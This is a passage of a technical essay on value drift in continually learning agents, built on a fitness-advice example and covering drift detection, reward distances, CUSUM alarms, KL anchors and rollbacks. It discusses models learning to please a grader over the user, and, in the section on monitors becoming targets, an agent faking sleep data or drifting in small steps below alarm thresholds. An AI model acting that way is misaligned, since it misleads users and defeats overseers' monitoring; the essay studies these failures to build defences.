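The theory and the o3 results concern training on many different tasks, and there are reasons to doubt that they extend to a single reward that keeps changing. One can infer that the effect might be the same because the goal "do what earns reward now" still fits the reward after every change, while "recommend long walks" does not.

Training may not favour reward-seeking when the best plan rarely changes. Suppose an agent with fixed habits loses 0.2 in reward a week for five weeks after each change, or 1.0 in total, while a reward-seeker loses the equivalent of 0.05 every week by working out which plan currently gets the most reward. The two break even if the best plan changes every 20 weeks. In the fitness example, the weights move every week, but the best plan changes only once in 26 weeks. Over that period the reward-seeker would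 lose 1.3 and the agent with fixed habits 1.0, so training would slightly favour the habit.

The agent also needs some concept of a grader before it can try to please one. A small network that chooses between two exercise plans has no such concept and will probably just lag behind the changes in its reward. A language model may have the concept from the start. If the fitness agent is a language model whose earlier training resembled o3's, it could already be a reward-seeker before its own reward changes.

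The motive to find out what the user currently wants would also survive every change in the reward, as long as the reward followed the user's wishes. Training can favour reward-seeking over this better motive only where the two lead to different behaviour, such as when a user gives high ratings to flattery they would rather not receive. Errors in the feedback may therefore matter more than how often the reward changes.

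An experiment could test the inference by giving several copies of one language model the same number of updates:

| Copy | Tasks | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One | One, fixed |
| Varied tasks | 26, trained together | One fixed reward per task |
| Changing reward | One | The same 26 rewards, one after another |

The rewards would have to make sense for every task, so they might concern style, length or caution. At regular intervals, researchers would give saved versions of each copy opposite beliefs about the grader and the user, and measure how far they sided with the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If the copy with a changing reward came to side with the grader more than the control did, that would support the inference. If only the copy with varied tasks did so, the effect would come from variety rather than change over time.

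The researchers should repeat the experiment with the reward changing at several speeds, because ordinary habits have time to adjust when it changes slowly. They should also have a simulated user state its wishes, and make the ratings contradict those wishes in a known share of cases. If the ratings never contradicted the wishes, the model would have no reason to learn to prefer the ratings. If it came to prefer them only as contradictions became more common, improving the feedback would be a more promising remedy than changing the reward less often.

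## Detecting drift without a fixed test set

Developers usually check for changes in a model by giving each version the same test. When an agent keeps learning from one user, that test soon goes out of date, because questions about summer walks reveal little about the agent's winter advice. A fixed test also catches only the problems its designers thought of. For example, none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. Evaluators can't return the agent to an earlier situation, because its user has since heard months of advice. If they score the agent with its current reward, they are using a scoring rule that has changed along with the behaviour.

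No available substitute fully replaces a fixed test set. Most compare the agent with an earlier version of itself, so developers have to start saving copies of the agent, its reward function and its records before they suspect a problem.

### Scoring both behaviours with both rewards

A crossed comparison takes the fewest resources of any substitute for a fixed test set. Evaluators score the old and new behaviour with both the old and new reward functions. In the fitness example, the old behaviour is plan B (protected sleep) and the new one is plan A (long walks).

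| | Original weights | Weights after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Old behaviour (plan B) | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| New behaviour (plan A) | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The useful comparisons are within each column, where the same reward function scores both behaviours. Comparing scores along a row means little, because multiplying all the new weights by ten would raise the new scores tenfold without changing any decision. Here each behaviour scores higher than the other under its own reward function, so the trade-offs have changed. The agent's own log contains only the top left and bottom right cells, so the change looks like progress from 0.70 to 0.79.

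An agent that had only become more skilful would score higher in both columns. For example, a version of plan B with slightly more walking, with scores of (0.65, 0.8, 0.7), earns 0.72 under the original weights and 0.685 under the new ones. An agent that had lost skill would score lower in both.

The comparison can't detect a flaw that both reward functions share. For example, attaching the step tracker to a paint shaker would score higher under both, which would look like a gain in skill.

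Old records can also mislead evaluators, who need to know what the old behaviour would achieve today. Suppose that in winter the user keeps up the long walks of plan A but would skip the short ones in plan B, so plan B would now score only 0.5 on steps. Under the original weights, plan B would earn 0.66, while plan A earns 0.68. Evaluators who relied on plan B's autumn figure of 0.70 would wrongly conclude that the new advice, plan A, was worse by the original standard.

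### Distances between reward functions

A crossed comparison covers only the behaviours that evaluators think to score. Two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour now and different behaviour later. Suppose a user likes swimming best, then cycling, then running, but the reward function ranks running above cycling. The agent will seem aligned while it can recommend swimming, but if the pool closes, it will recommend running when the user would prefer cycling.

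Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a way to compare reward functions directly, without training an agent on either. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences that can't affect the best policy. A designer might, for example, give an agent extra points for approaching a goal and take them away again when it retreats. This is called potential shaping, and it changes the rewards but not which policy is best. EPIC converts each reward function R into a standard form:

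C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the agent takes action a in situation s and ends up in s′, and E is an average over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions (steps from one situation to the next), and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

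The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.7 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

The fitness reward depends only on a day's results, so the first step only subtracts a constant. The choice of transitions matters much more. The table compares the original weights with later ones over two sets of days. In the first set, the three scores vary independently and by equal amounts. The second set contains only the two kinds of day that plans A and B produce.

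| Weeks elapsed | Distance when scores vary freely | Distance using only plans A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 26 | 0.26 | 1 |

With freely varying scores, the distance between the two reward functions is tiny when the advice switches, then grows for months although the advice stays the same. With only two plans, the distance jumps from its minimum to its maximum in the fourth week, because the reward functions now rank the plans in opposite orders. Both columns are correct, but an alarm based on the first would need a very low threshold to catch the switch, and one based on the second would miss any change that concerned a third plan.

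Gleave and colleagues showed the danger of narrow coverage with a reward function called Mirage. In a simulated maze, it matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 when measured on the routes of an expert, who never went near the spot, but 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random movement. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst reward functions in the study. A fitness agent that has settled on one plan resembles the expert, so its own records are unlikely to reveal loopholes in its reward.

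Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the harm. If an agent follows the best policy for reward function R₂ when R₁ is the right one, its loss according to R₁ is at most

16K‖R₁‖D/(1 − γ)

‖R₁‖ is the typical size of the reward, and K, which is at least 1, grows when the chosen transitions underrepresent the ones the agent will meet. For the fitness agent, this limit on the loss is too loose to help. Even with K at 1 and γ at 0, the limit is about 2.1 for a distance of 0.26 and a typical reward of 0.5, although no reward in the example can exceed 1. The actual loss from switching to plan A is 0.02.

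Later distances improve on EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC may evaluate a learned reward function in situations far from its training data, where its outputs are unreliable. The paper's measure, DARD, takes into account which transitions can really happen. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances that bound the worst possible loss from below as well as above, so a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

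Evaluators still need to interpret these distances carefully when estimating them from samples. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues measured 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 between exact opposites. The estimates ranked the pairs correctly but were far too high. Developers would therefore need to measure the estimated distance when nothing has changed, and raise an alarm only above that level.

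A reward function can move away from a reference and still train an agent well. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote reward functions for simulated robots after seeing how the trained robots behaved. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each revision and the reward function supplied with the task. Over five rounds on ten tasks for a robot arm, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of task and method and rose in ten. It was almost unrelated to how well the robots performed, with a correlation of −0.08. The distance is therefore more useful for choosing which revisions to inspect than for judging whether they are good.

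### A reference agent on the same inputs

Reward distances don't measure what the agent has learned. In the earlier example with outdated value estimates, the reward function favoured plan A from the fourth week, but the agent didn't switch to it until the eleventh. To detect such a change, developers can keep a reference agent, a saved copy of the agent and its reward function that is never updated. Each morning both agents receive the same data and recommend a plan, but the user sees only the current agent's advice. Because the weather and the user's health are the same for both, any difference in their advice must come from the agents.

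Language-model developers can already automate part of this. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped the descriptions into general claims, such as "one version uses more tables". The researchers then checked the claims on 500 new prompts. The method revealed undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

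The method can find changes that evaluators didn't anticipate, but only if those changes appear in the answers. One model had been trained to give risky financial advice, and the claim that its advice was harmful applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. At that rate, a spot check of 20 prompts would miss the behaviour about half the time. Another model had been trained to assume that its user was a woman. The method missed this because the assumption never became explicit in the answers.

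The comparison is harder when the agent keeps notes. If evaluators give the saved reference agent the current notes, months of recorded praise for long walks may change its advice too and hide the drift. If they give it the original notes, it no longer receives the same inputs as the current agent. They can test it with both sets. If it recommends plan B with the old notes and plan A with the new ones, the change in notes is enough to explain the switch.

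A reference agent also gets worse at its job as the world changes, so some disagreements will arise because it doesn't know about changes such as the user's new knee injury. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a fixed policy to measure this kind of change. It records patterns that appear in most of the policy's successful runs, such as finding a key before reaching a door, and tracks whether they keep appearing. If a share p of the original runs succeeded and the probabilities of different runs have shifted by a total of ε, the share of successes containing a given pattern can fall by at most ε/p. With p at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, a pattern found in 90% of successes must still appear in at least 70%.

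In two registered studies, each with 64 streams of experience, the loss of these patterns predicted that an agent was about to fail. In a fitness agent, the lost pattern might be that a rest day used to come before most good weeks and no longer does. Tracking such losses would help developers tell whether the world or the agent has changed, but only while they keep the definition of a good week fixed.

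### Switchback experiments

Nobody follows the reference agent's advice, so developers can't observe its consequences. To learn what plan B would achieve this winter, they have to let the user follow it for a while. They can do this in a switchback experiment, where they alternate between two policies in normal use and compare the results, as Lyft did to test its matching system. Behdin and colleagues recommend such experiments as an ongoing check after release.

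The fitness agent and its reference copy could take turns advising the user for two weeks at a time, with evaluators ignoring the first week of each turn while the user adjusts. The results would give current figures for all four cells of the crossed comparison.

The test would need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation being the typical size of day-to-day variation) at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need about

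2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 days

under each agent. One user provides 91 usable days in half a year, so the test would take nine users, and more if one day's score depends on the last. Pooling users also assumes that their agents have drifted in the same direction, which is doubtful when each agent learns from a different person.

Alternation works at Lyft because the market settles within hours. A person who has come to enjoy long walks over four months won't stop enjoying them when the old agent takes over for two weeks. The experiment therefore measures the immediate effect of each agent's advice on the user as they are now, but not the changes the agent has already made in the user.

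### Asking people who have not used the agent

Because the agent may have influenced its user, developers could also ask people who have never used it to judge its trade-offs instead of its individual answers. At the start, the fitness agent would give up 0.1 on the sleep score to gain 0.1 on steps. After 26 weeks, it would give up 0.35 for the same gain. Developers could turn these trade-offs into two plans, stated in minutes of sleep and thousands of steps, and ask which one suits someone who wants to get fitter. If they asked new people every month, none of the answers would reflect long exposure to the agent.

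People find it easier to judge whether an agent completed its task than whether it did so acceptably. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters provide weak evidence about people in general, but value drift often concerns whether an agent does its task acceptably.

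Raters also need to see the quantities that matter, including ones like force that are hard to judge from a video. One robot in the study scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A panel might likewise approve of a cheerful exercise plan if it saw only the plan and not the hours of sleep lost to it.

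Even a well-informed panel can only establish what other people would want. Most members might reject plan A, while the user is glad to lose the sleep because they are training for a charity walk. The panel is most useful when a user's approval has risen and developers want to know whether outsiders see any reason for it.

### Measuring changes inside the model

If a change rarely appears in an agent's answers, evaluators can look for it in the network. A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations, and some personality traits correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, called a persona vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can find a persona vector from a plain-language description of the trait, and developers can use it to monitor the trait without retraining the model.

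If v is the direction for flattery and h₀ and h₁ are the average activations of the old and new versions on the same prompts, the change in flattery is v · (h₁ − h₀), which is how far the activations have moved along that direction. For the fitness agent, evaluators might look for a direction for putting steps ahead of sleep, but such a narrow preference may not have one. Even if it does, further training might change how the network represents the preference, and a direction taken from the old version would then give misleading readings for the new one.

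Persona vectors work only for traits that somebody thought to describe. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, which needs no such description. It learns a shared set of features from the activations of two models, and evaluators then look for features active in only one of them. The paper extends the method to models with different architectures, which would help if a company replaced the language model underneath a user's agent.

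*Diff Mining* (2026) examines the scores a model gives to every possible next word before it chooses one. Suppose the chance that an agent starts a sentence by recommending a walk rises from 2% to 6%. Most of its answers would look the same as before, but the scores would show the change. In the paper's tests, such differences exposed hidden training objectives even on unrelated text, including in harder cases where an earlier method had failed. A method like this might have found the assumption about women that Kempf and colleagues missed. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

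All these measurements are much better at finding a difference than at explaining it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have trouble attributing a feature in a retrained model to the retraining, and that the features they extract may not faithfully reflect what the network represents. Attribution would be even harder for an agent that updates every day, because its changes don't come from a single training run. A network can also change internally while its choices stay the same, so a changed measurement is mainly a reason to test the agent's behaviour on the relevant trade-off.

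### How long a slow change takes to detect

Whatever they measure, developers must decide when a change is too large to be chance. A check that looks at one day at a time easily misses a small, lasting shift, so factories have long used the cumulative sum chart, which adds up evidence over many days. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the rule. Let Xₙ be the score on day n, measured in standard deviations, and μ₀ its normal average. The running total starts at zero and changes each day to

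Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + Xₙ − μ₀ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold h. Each day the chart subtracts the allowance k, so the total tends to fall back to zero unless scores stay above normal. The best allowance is half the shift developers want to detect. To detect a fall in the score, they use the same chart with the signs reversed.

The average time until an alarm has a convenient approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund. If the true shift is δ, then with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166,

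average days to alarm ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Suppose developers want to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and set k = 0.1 and h = 10. With the shift present, Δ is 0.1 and 2Δb is 2.233, so the average delay is (0.107 + 2.233 − 1)/0.02, or about 67 days. With no shift, Δ is −0.1, and the same formula gives an average time to a false alarm of (9.330 − 2.233 − 1)/0.02, or about 305 days. The approximation is good when daily values are independent and normally distributed. *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) shows it agreeing with simulations to within about 1% on a similar chart.

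A lower threshold gives faster detection at the price of more false alarms.

| Threshold | Average days to detect a shift of 0.2 | Average days between false alarms | False alarms in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 60 | 12 |
| 7.5 | 45 | 146 | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 305 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 114 | 1,056 | 0.7 |

If a real shift occurs once every two years, developers using a threshold of 5 would investigate about a dozen false alarms for each real shift, and might stop taking the alarms seriously.

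In the fitness example, switching to plan A lowers the score under the original weights by 0.02. If that score normally varies by 0.1 from day to day, the fall is 0.2 standard deviations. The advice switches in the fourth week, so a chart of the total score would detect the fall around week 13 on average, halfway through the example. The delay is long because the gain in steps offsets most of the loss of sleep. The sleep score alone falls by 0.3. If it normally varies by 0.15 from day to day, that fall is two standard deviations, and a chart of sleep with the same settings would detect it in about six days. Developers should therefore chart each signal separately as well as the total.

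Watching more signals produces more false alarms. One chart for rises and one for falls on each of the three signals makes six charts, and together they would give a false alarm about every 51 days if they were independent. To restore the rate of one in 305 days, the threshold would have to rise to about 17.4. The sleep chart would then take about ten days to raise an alarm instead of six, which is a small delay, but a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take 137 days to detect.

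Real scores also depend on the previous day's scores. Bourazas gives an example in which a chart designed for a false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38 when neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each day's score from earlier ones and chart the errors. This requires a stable period to learn the normal pattern from, and a fitness agent that starts adapting on its first day may never have one. Charting the difference between the current agent and the reference agent helps, since a bad winter affects the scores of both.

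A gradual change is harder to catch than a sudden one. If a score moved evenly by 0.2 standard deviations over 26 weeks, the shift would stay below the allowance for the first 13 weeks, and during that time the total would still tend to fall back to zero.

Developers can make a known change to the agent's rewards to measure how often their monitors miss one. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to disturb the rewards during development to see whether the agent can handle the change. A team could also use this exercise to test its monitors, by shifting the reward weights in a simulated copy of the agent and counting the days until somebody notices.

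### When the monitor becomes a target

Developers who have a reliable alarm may want to train the agent to avoid setting it off. The agent then learns whatever prevents the alarm, which may not be giving better advice. For example, if training penalised every fall in recorded sleep, the agent might learn to have the user wear the tracker while reading in bed.

Small losses would also help an agent avoid detection. A lasting loss of 0.05 standard deviations would set off the chart with a threshold of 10 every 188 days on average, compared with every 305 days when nothing is wrong. It would take years to tell those two alarm rates apart. If developers also reset the chart's baseline every month, the agent could lose another 0.05 standard deviations each time, or 0.3 in half a year.

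The same pressure can distort internal measurements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes using persona vectors during training to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. This may work, but a low reading on the same vector is then weaker evidence that the trait is absent, because training might have moved the trait to a part of the network that the vector doesn't measure.

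Developers who adjust an agent until the monitor's alarms stop, or who release whichever version sets off the fewest, are selecting against the monitor by hand, even if no algorithm does so. They need at least one measurement that they don't use to train the agent or choose between versions. Even this measurement protects them less and less if they change the agent every time the result is bad.

### Whether the change was wanted

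None of these measurements can distinguish a wanted change from an unwanted one. A statistical test can show that a change is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can show the same for a change the user asked for.

The chart can at least help developers ask about the right period. Bourazas estimates the start of a shift as the day after the running total was last at zero, so developers could look up what the agent recommended that week and what feedback came just before. They would still have to ask the user whether the change was welcome.

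## Limiting drift and undoing it

An alarm is useful only if developers can act on it. They can limit in advance how far an agent's policy or reward may move, and return the agent to an earlier state if those limits prove too loose. Both measures can also block or undo changes the user wanted.

### Penalties for leaving an earlier policy

The most common limit subtracts a penalty from the reward. The agent then maximises

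E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the reward, π is the agent's policy, and π_ref is a reference policy, or anchor, usually an earlier version of π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the actions a that the agent takes. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

Developers often use this penalty when they train language models on human ratings, though some recent recipes for reasoning models omit it, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The paper also notes that the penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't make the reward more accurate.

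The choice of anchor matters a great deal. Suppose the original fitness agent recommends plan A (long walks) on 10% of days and plan B (protected sleep) on the rest, and β is 0.1. The reward weights change over 26 weeks as before, and each week training finds the best policy under the new weights and the penalty. With two plans, that policy follows a simple rule, where L is plan A's lead in reward:

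odds of plan A = odds of plan A under the anchor × e^(L/β)

| Week | Plan A's lead | Plan A's share of days, original agent as anchor | Plan A's share of days, last week's version as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 10% | 8% |
| 13 | 0.06 | 17% | 69% |
| 26 | 0.14 | 31% | over 99.9% |

The penalty is equally strong in both cases, but a moving anchor applies it only to the latest week's change, so each week's lead multiplies the odds again. A fixed anchor applies it to the total change, which holds plan A to 31%. But a user who really wanted long walks would then get them on fewer than a third of days.

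### How small steps add up

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a divergence into a limit on behaviour. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions, and

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

An update with a divergence of 0.0002 can therefore change the probability of an action by at most √0.0001, or 0.01. These limits add up over successive updates. After 100 such updates the combined limit is 1, which rules nothing out because no probability can change by more than 1. At one update every two hours, 100 updates take just over eight days.

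*MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026) derives a limit of this kind for a proposed learning architecture, and *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) extends it to rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent makes H decisions in a row, one update can change its average reward per decision by at most √(H × KL/2). For a week of daily recommendations, H is 7 and the limit per update is 0.026, so the guarantee runs out after 38 updates, or just over three days.

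Real drift may be much slower. Updates in random directions would largely cancel, and 100 of them would typically move a probability by about 0.1. But a reward that steadily favours plan A pushes every update the same way. An agent could then go from recommending plan A on 1% of days to 99% in about 140 updates, or less than 12 days, with a divergence of only about 0.0002 per update.

Ariq and Shahid therefore advise developers to limit the total change as well as the change in each update, and to compare the agent regularly with a stable reference policy. If the total divergence from the original policy stays below 0.02, no action's probability can change by more than 0.1, no matter how many updates the agent goes through.

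### Why researchers move the anchor

Researchers who want higher scores often choose a moving anchor. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the anchor is reset to the current policy at regular intervals, which prevents any single large change but allows steady progress. In a long training run described in NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the penalty for moving away from a fixed anchor came to dominate the training signal, and the policy's updates shrank. The researchers then moved the anchor to a recent version of the policy whenever progress stalled or scores fell, and the model resumed improving.

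*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a moving anchor with a fixed one whose penalty weakens over time. If the reward stays the same and each round of training finds the best policy, n rounds with a moving anchor lead to the same policy as a fixed anchor with the penalty divided by n. Moving the anchor did better in practice, probably because it kept each round close to what had just worked. But the equivalence implies that repeated moves weaken the anchor's limit on value drift. After 26 weekly moves, the anchor has in effect a twenty-sixth of its original strength.

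Other methods loosen the limit. *STABLE* (2026) adjusts the penalty automatically to keep a network within a fixed distance of its solution to the previous task, so the network can move that distance again with each new task. *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) proposes a penalty that weakens as the policy moves towards promising regions far from its anchor. This helps an agent that is improving, but if the reward is wrong, the penalty weakens as the agent drifts further from its anchor.

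A fixed anchor always reduces the reward an agent can earn, at least in principle. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study language models whose written reasoning becomes hard for people to read. They prove that for any cap on how far a model may drift from ordinary human language, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward. They don't establish how much reward is lost under a given cap, and it may be very little. The loss isn't always bad, since the anchor is meant to give up some of the current reward when that reward is wrong.

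One compromise is to keep the anchor fixed between reviews and move it only after the user has seen the changes and agreed to them, much as a developer might treat a new reward as a separate release.

### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

A limit on average change can miss a large change in a rare situation. If a fitness agent's user is injured on 1% of days, the agent could completely reverse its advice for those days while its average behaviour moved by only 0.01. Ariq and Shahid therefore check the worst case. Their gate compares the agent's current version with a proposed one on stored examples that developers have kept out of training, and accepts as much of the proposed change as it can without exceeding a divergence of 0.05 on any example.

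They tested the gate on a program that recognises six physical activities from smartphone sensors, updating it with data from five groups of people in turn. Without the gate, the program ended with an average accuracy of 93.04% and had lost 1.01 percentage points from its best results on each group. The gate reduced this forgetting to zero but also cut accuracy to 88.48%. A program that never updated after the first group reached 84.42%, so the gate removed just over half of the accuracy gained from further learning. Even with the gate, a divergence of 0.05 per update leaves no guarantee after seven updates.

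Small changes in action can also lead to large changes in outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained agents to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. An agent under an ordinary divergence penalty stayed close to the original policy but tended to give slightly less insulin each time, and the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. A fitness agent could similarly suggest each night that its user go to bed two minutes later than the night before. Each suggestion would be close to the original advice, but after a month the user would be going to bed an hour later.

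Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalised changes in occupancy, meaning how often the agent reaches each situation and what it does there. They scored the agents with the true reward, which reflected the patients' health, and reported the best result for each kind of limit.

| Agent | True reward (thousands, higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, no limit | −599.0 |
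| Same reward, limit on actions | −73.4 |
| Same reward, limit on occupancy | −48.9 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Limiting occupancy prevented most of the harm and still let the agent improve. The method is harder to apply to an agent in use, because the user's situation also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the user walks less in January, the penalty might push the agent to restore October's step counts.

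The anchor itself may also be unreliable. Many language-model agents use a model that predicts human text as their anchor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that a penalty for departing from such a model may not reliably control a very capable agent. A predictor that is uncertain what a trusted person would do must give some probability to things the person would never do. If it gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, taking that action once adds only log 100, or about 4.6, to the agent's penalty. Spread over 1,000 decisions, that is 0.0046 per decision. Cohen and colleagues think present systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but when they trained a language model, they found some signs that it could matter in practice.

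### Limits on the reward

In the two-level scheme, developers can also limit how far user feedback moves the reward. Keeping the weights within a permanent range around their original values gives a much stronger guarantee than capping each week's change, which the 26-week example shows isn't enough.

Suppose no weight may move by more than r from its original value, and the three weights always add up to 1. Then at most r of weight can move from some signals to others. Since every signal scores between 0 and 1, this can change one plan's lead over another by at most 2r. If the agent picks the best plan under the new weights, that plan can be at most 2r worse than the best one, measured by the original weights. With r at 0.03, the loss is at most 0.06, regardless of the number of updates or available plans. Plan B would also stay ahead in this example, because plan A still trails by 0.002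 at the extreme weights of 0.43, 0.37 and 0.20.

A similar limit is possible when the reward is a neural network with no simple weights. Developers could keep the original network and force the adapted one to stay within 0.03 of its output for the same day, which again limits the loss to 0.06. The guarantee covers only the scores the agent receives, so it doesn't help if the agent fakes its step count. The limit also prevents users from making large changes they want.

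Developers can delay drift by changing the reward more slowly than the policy adapts, but this doesn't limit the total change. If they kept each change the same size but waited the 22 days the agent needs to adapt to it, the reward would favour plan A from about the thirteenth week instead of the fourth. The user would have nine more weeks to notice how the reward was changing.

A constraint that feedback cannot alter protects a single chosen outcome. Suppose the agent has to keep the average sleep score at 0.7 or above. If plan A scores 0.5 on sleep and plan B scores 0.8, the agent could choose plan A on at most a third of days, whatever the reward weights. If the constraint applied to each night separately, the agent could never choose plan A. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints like these only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. The objection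 is fair, but a minimum amount of sleep is easier to choose, and to explain to a user, than the right trade-off between sleep and steps. Users should still be able to change the minimum through a separate setting that explains the consequences, so that they can't lower it by accident when they rate a pleasant walk.

### Two tests of drift control in training

Two studies from 2026 tested ways to limit drift in language models. Both concern training runs, not agents in use.

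Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, scored answers with a preference model that has three dimensions, such as factual accuracy against fluency. They wanted to stop the language model from improving on one dimension at the expense of the others. Their drift controller calculates each dimension's share of the variation in scores, α(t), and compares the shares with those at the start of training:

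D(t) = KL(α(t) ‖ α(0))

If D exceeds 0.2, the controller gives less weight to the dimension that has grown and more to the others, and it increases the penalty for leaving the reference policy. If the three shares started equal, one would have to reach about 64% before the controller made these changes. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automated judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length.

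| Passes through the training data | Controller off | Controller on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| 2 | 55.9 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| 4 | 51.5 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 47.8 | 56.5 |

The controller made little difference at first and lowered the score after the second pass, but by the fifth it raised the score by almost nine points. With a threshold of 0.05, the controller corrected too early. The score after three passes was 52.4, slightly worse than with no controller, because the model couldn't concentrate on a dimension even when there was good reason to.

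It is less clear that the controller worked as Umer and colleagues describe. With the controller off, D was only 0.11 after three passes, yet a controller set to act only when D reached 0.4 still raised the score to 55.6. The paper gives only the final values of D, so D may have been higher earlier in the run. If it wasn't, something else must explain part of the gain.

The method also depends on a fixed preference model. Umer and colleagues froze theirs mainly because retraining it would make the starting shares meaningless. In the two-level scheme, the reward changes by design, so a similar controller would have to track measurements whose scale stays the same, such as hours of sleep.

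In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to operate everyday apps by writing code. They use "policy drift" to mean that the model's behaviour moves away from what the training method assumes, often by becoming too narrow. They traced the drift to four causes and tested their remedies by retraining the model with one remedy removed at a time. The model trained with all the remedies completed 79.5% of test tasks.

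| Cause of drift | Remedy | Percentage points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same tasks narrows the model's behaviour | Penalty with the original model as a fixed anchor | 7.0 |
| Later updates reuse attempts by an older policy | One update per batch of attempts | 17.4 |
| Long attempts count for less per word | Equal weight for every word the model writes | 5.4 |
| Partial credit rewards the wrong things | Reward only for complete success | 1.8 |

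Each figure comes from one run, so the small ones may be due to chance. The first remedy matters most for value drift. Without the penalty, the variety of the model's actions collapsed after about 70 of the 90 updates, and its score on a separate set of tasks stalled. User feedback can correct a reward only while the agent still tries more than one plan, so a weak fixed anchor might make an agent easier to correct. NVIDIA's experience suggests this benefit may not last in longer runs. Pu and colleagues also kept the reward fixed and measured task success, so their results don't show whether an anchor would keep an agent's values steady while its reward changed.

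### What a rollback has to restore

When limits fail, developers could correct the reward and let the agent keep learning until the drift is undone. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, using a large model in place of human raters. In each round they collected new ratings, retrained the reward and trained the policy again. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had exploited the reward early. Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

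Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping the ratings from every round. This suggests that developers should go back to an old policy but keep the feedback they have gathered since. However, the simulated rater's preferences never changed, and a real user's old ratings may no longer reflect what they want.

Developers have to save several parts of an agent together: the policy, the value function, the reward weights, the memory and the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the network). Restoring only some of them can undo the rollback. If developers restore everything in the fitness agent except its reward weights, it starts again with plan B, which it values at 0.70, against 0.68 for plan A. But plan B earns only 0.65 under the unrestored weights. If the agent corrects its estimate by a tenth of the gap each time, it will switch back to plan A after five visits.

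Restoring only the reward weights fails in a different way. If the agent has learned to value plan A at 0.79 and plan B at 0.65, its estimate for plan A will fall towards 0.68 under the original weights. That is still higher than its estimate for plan B, so it will keep recommending plan A's long walks unless it tries plan B again.

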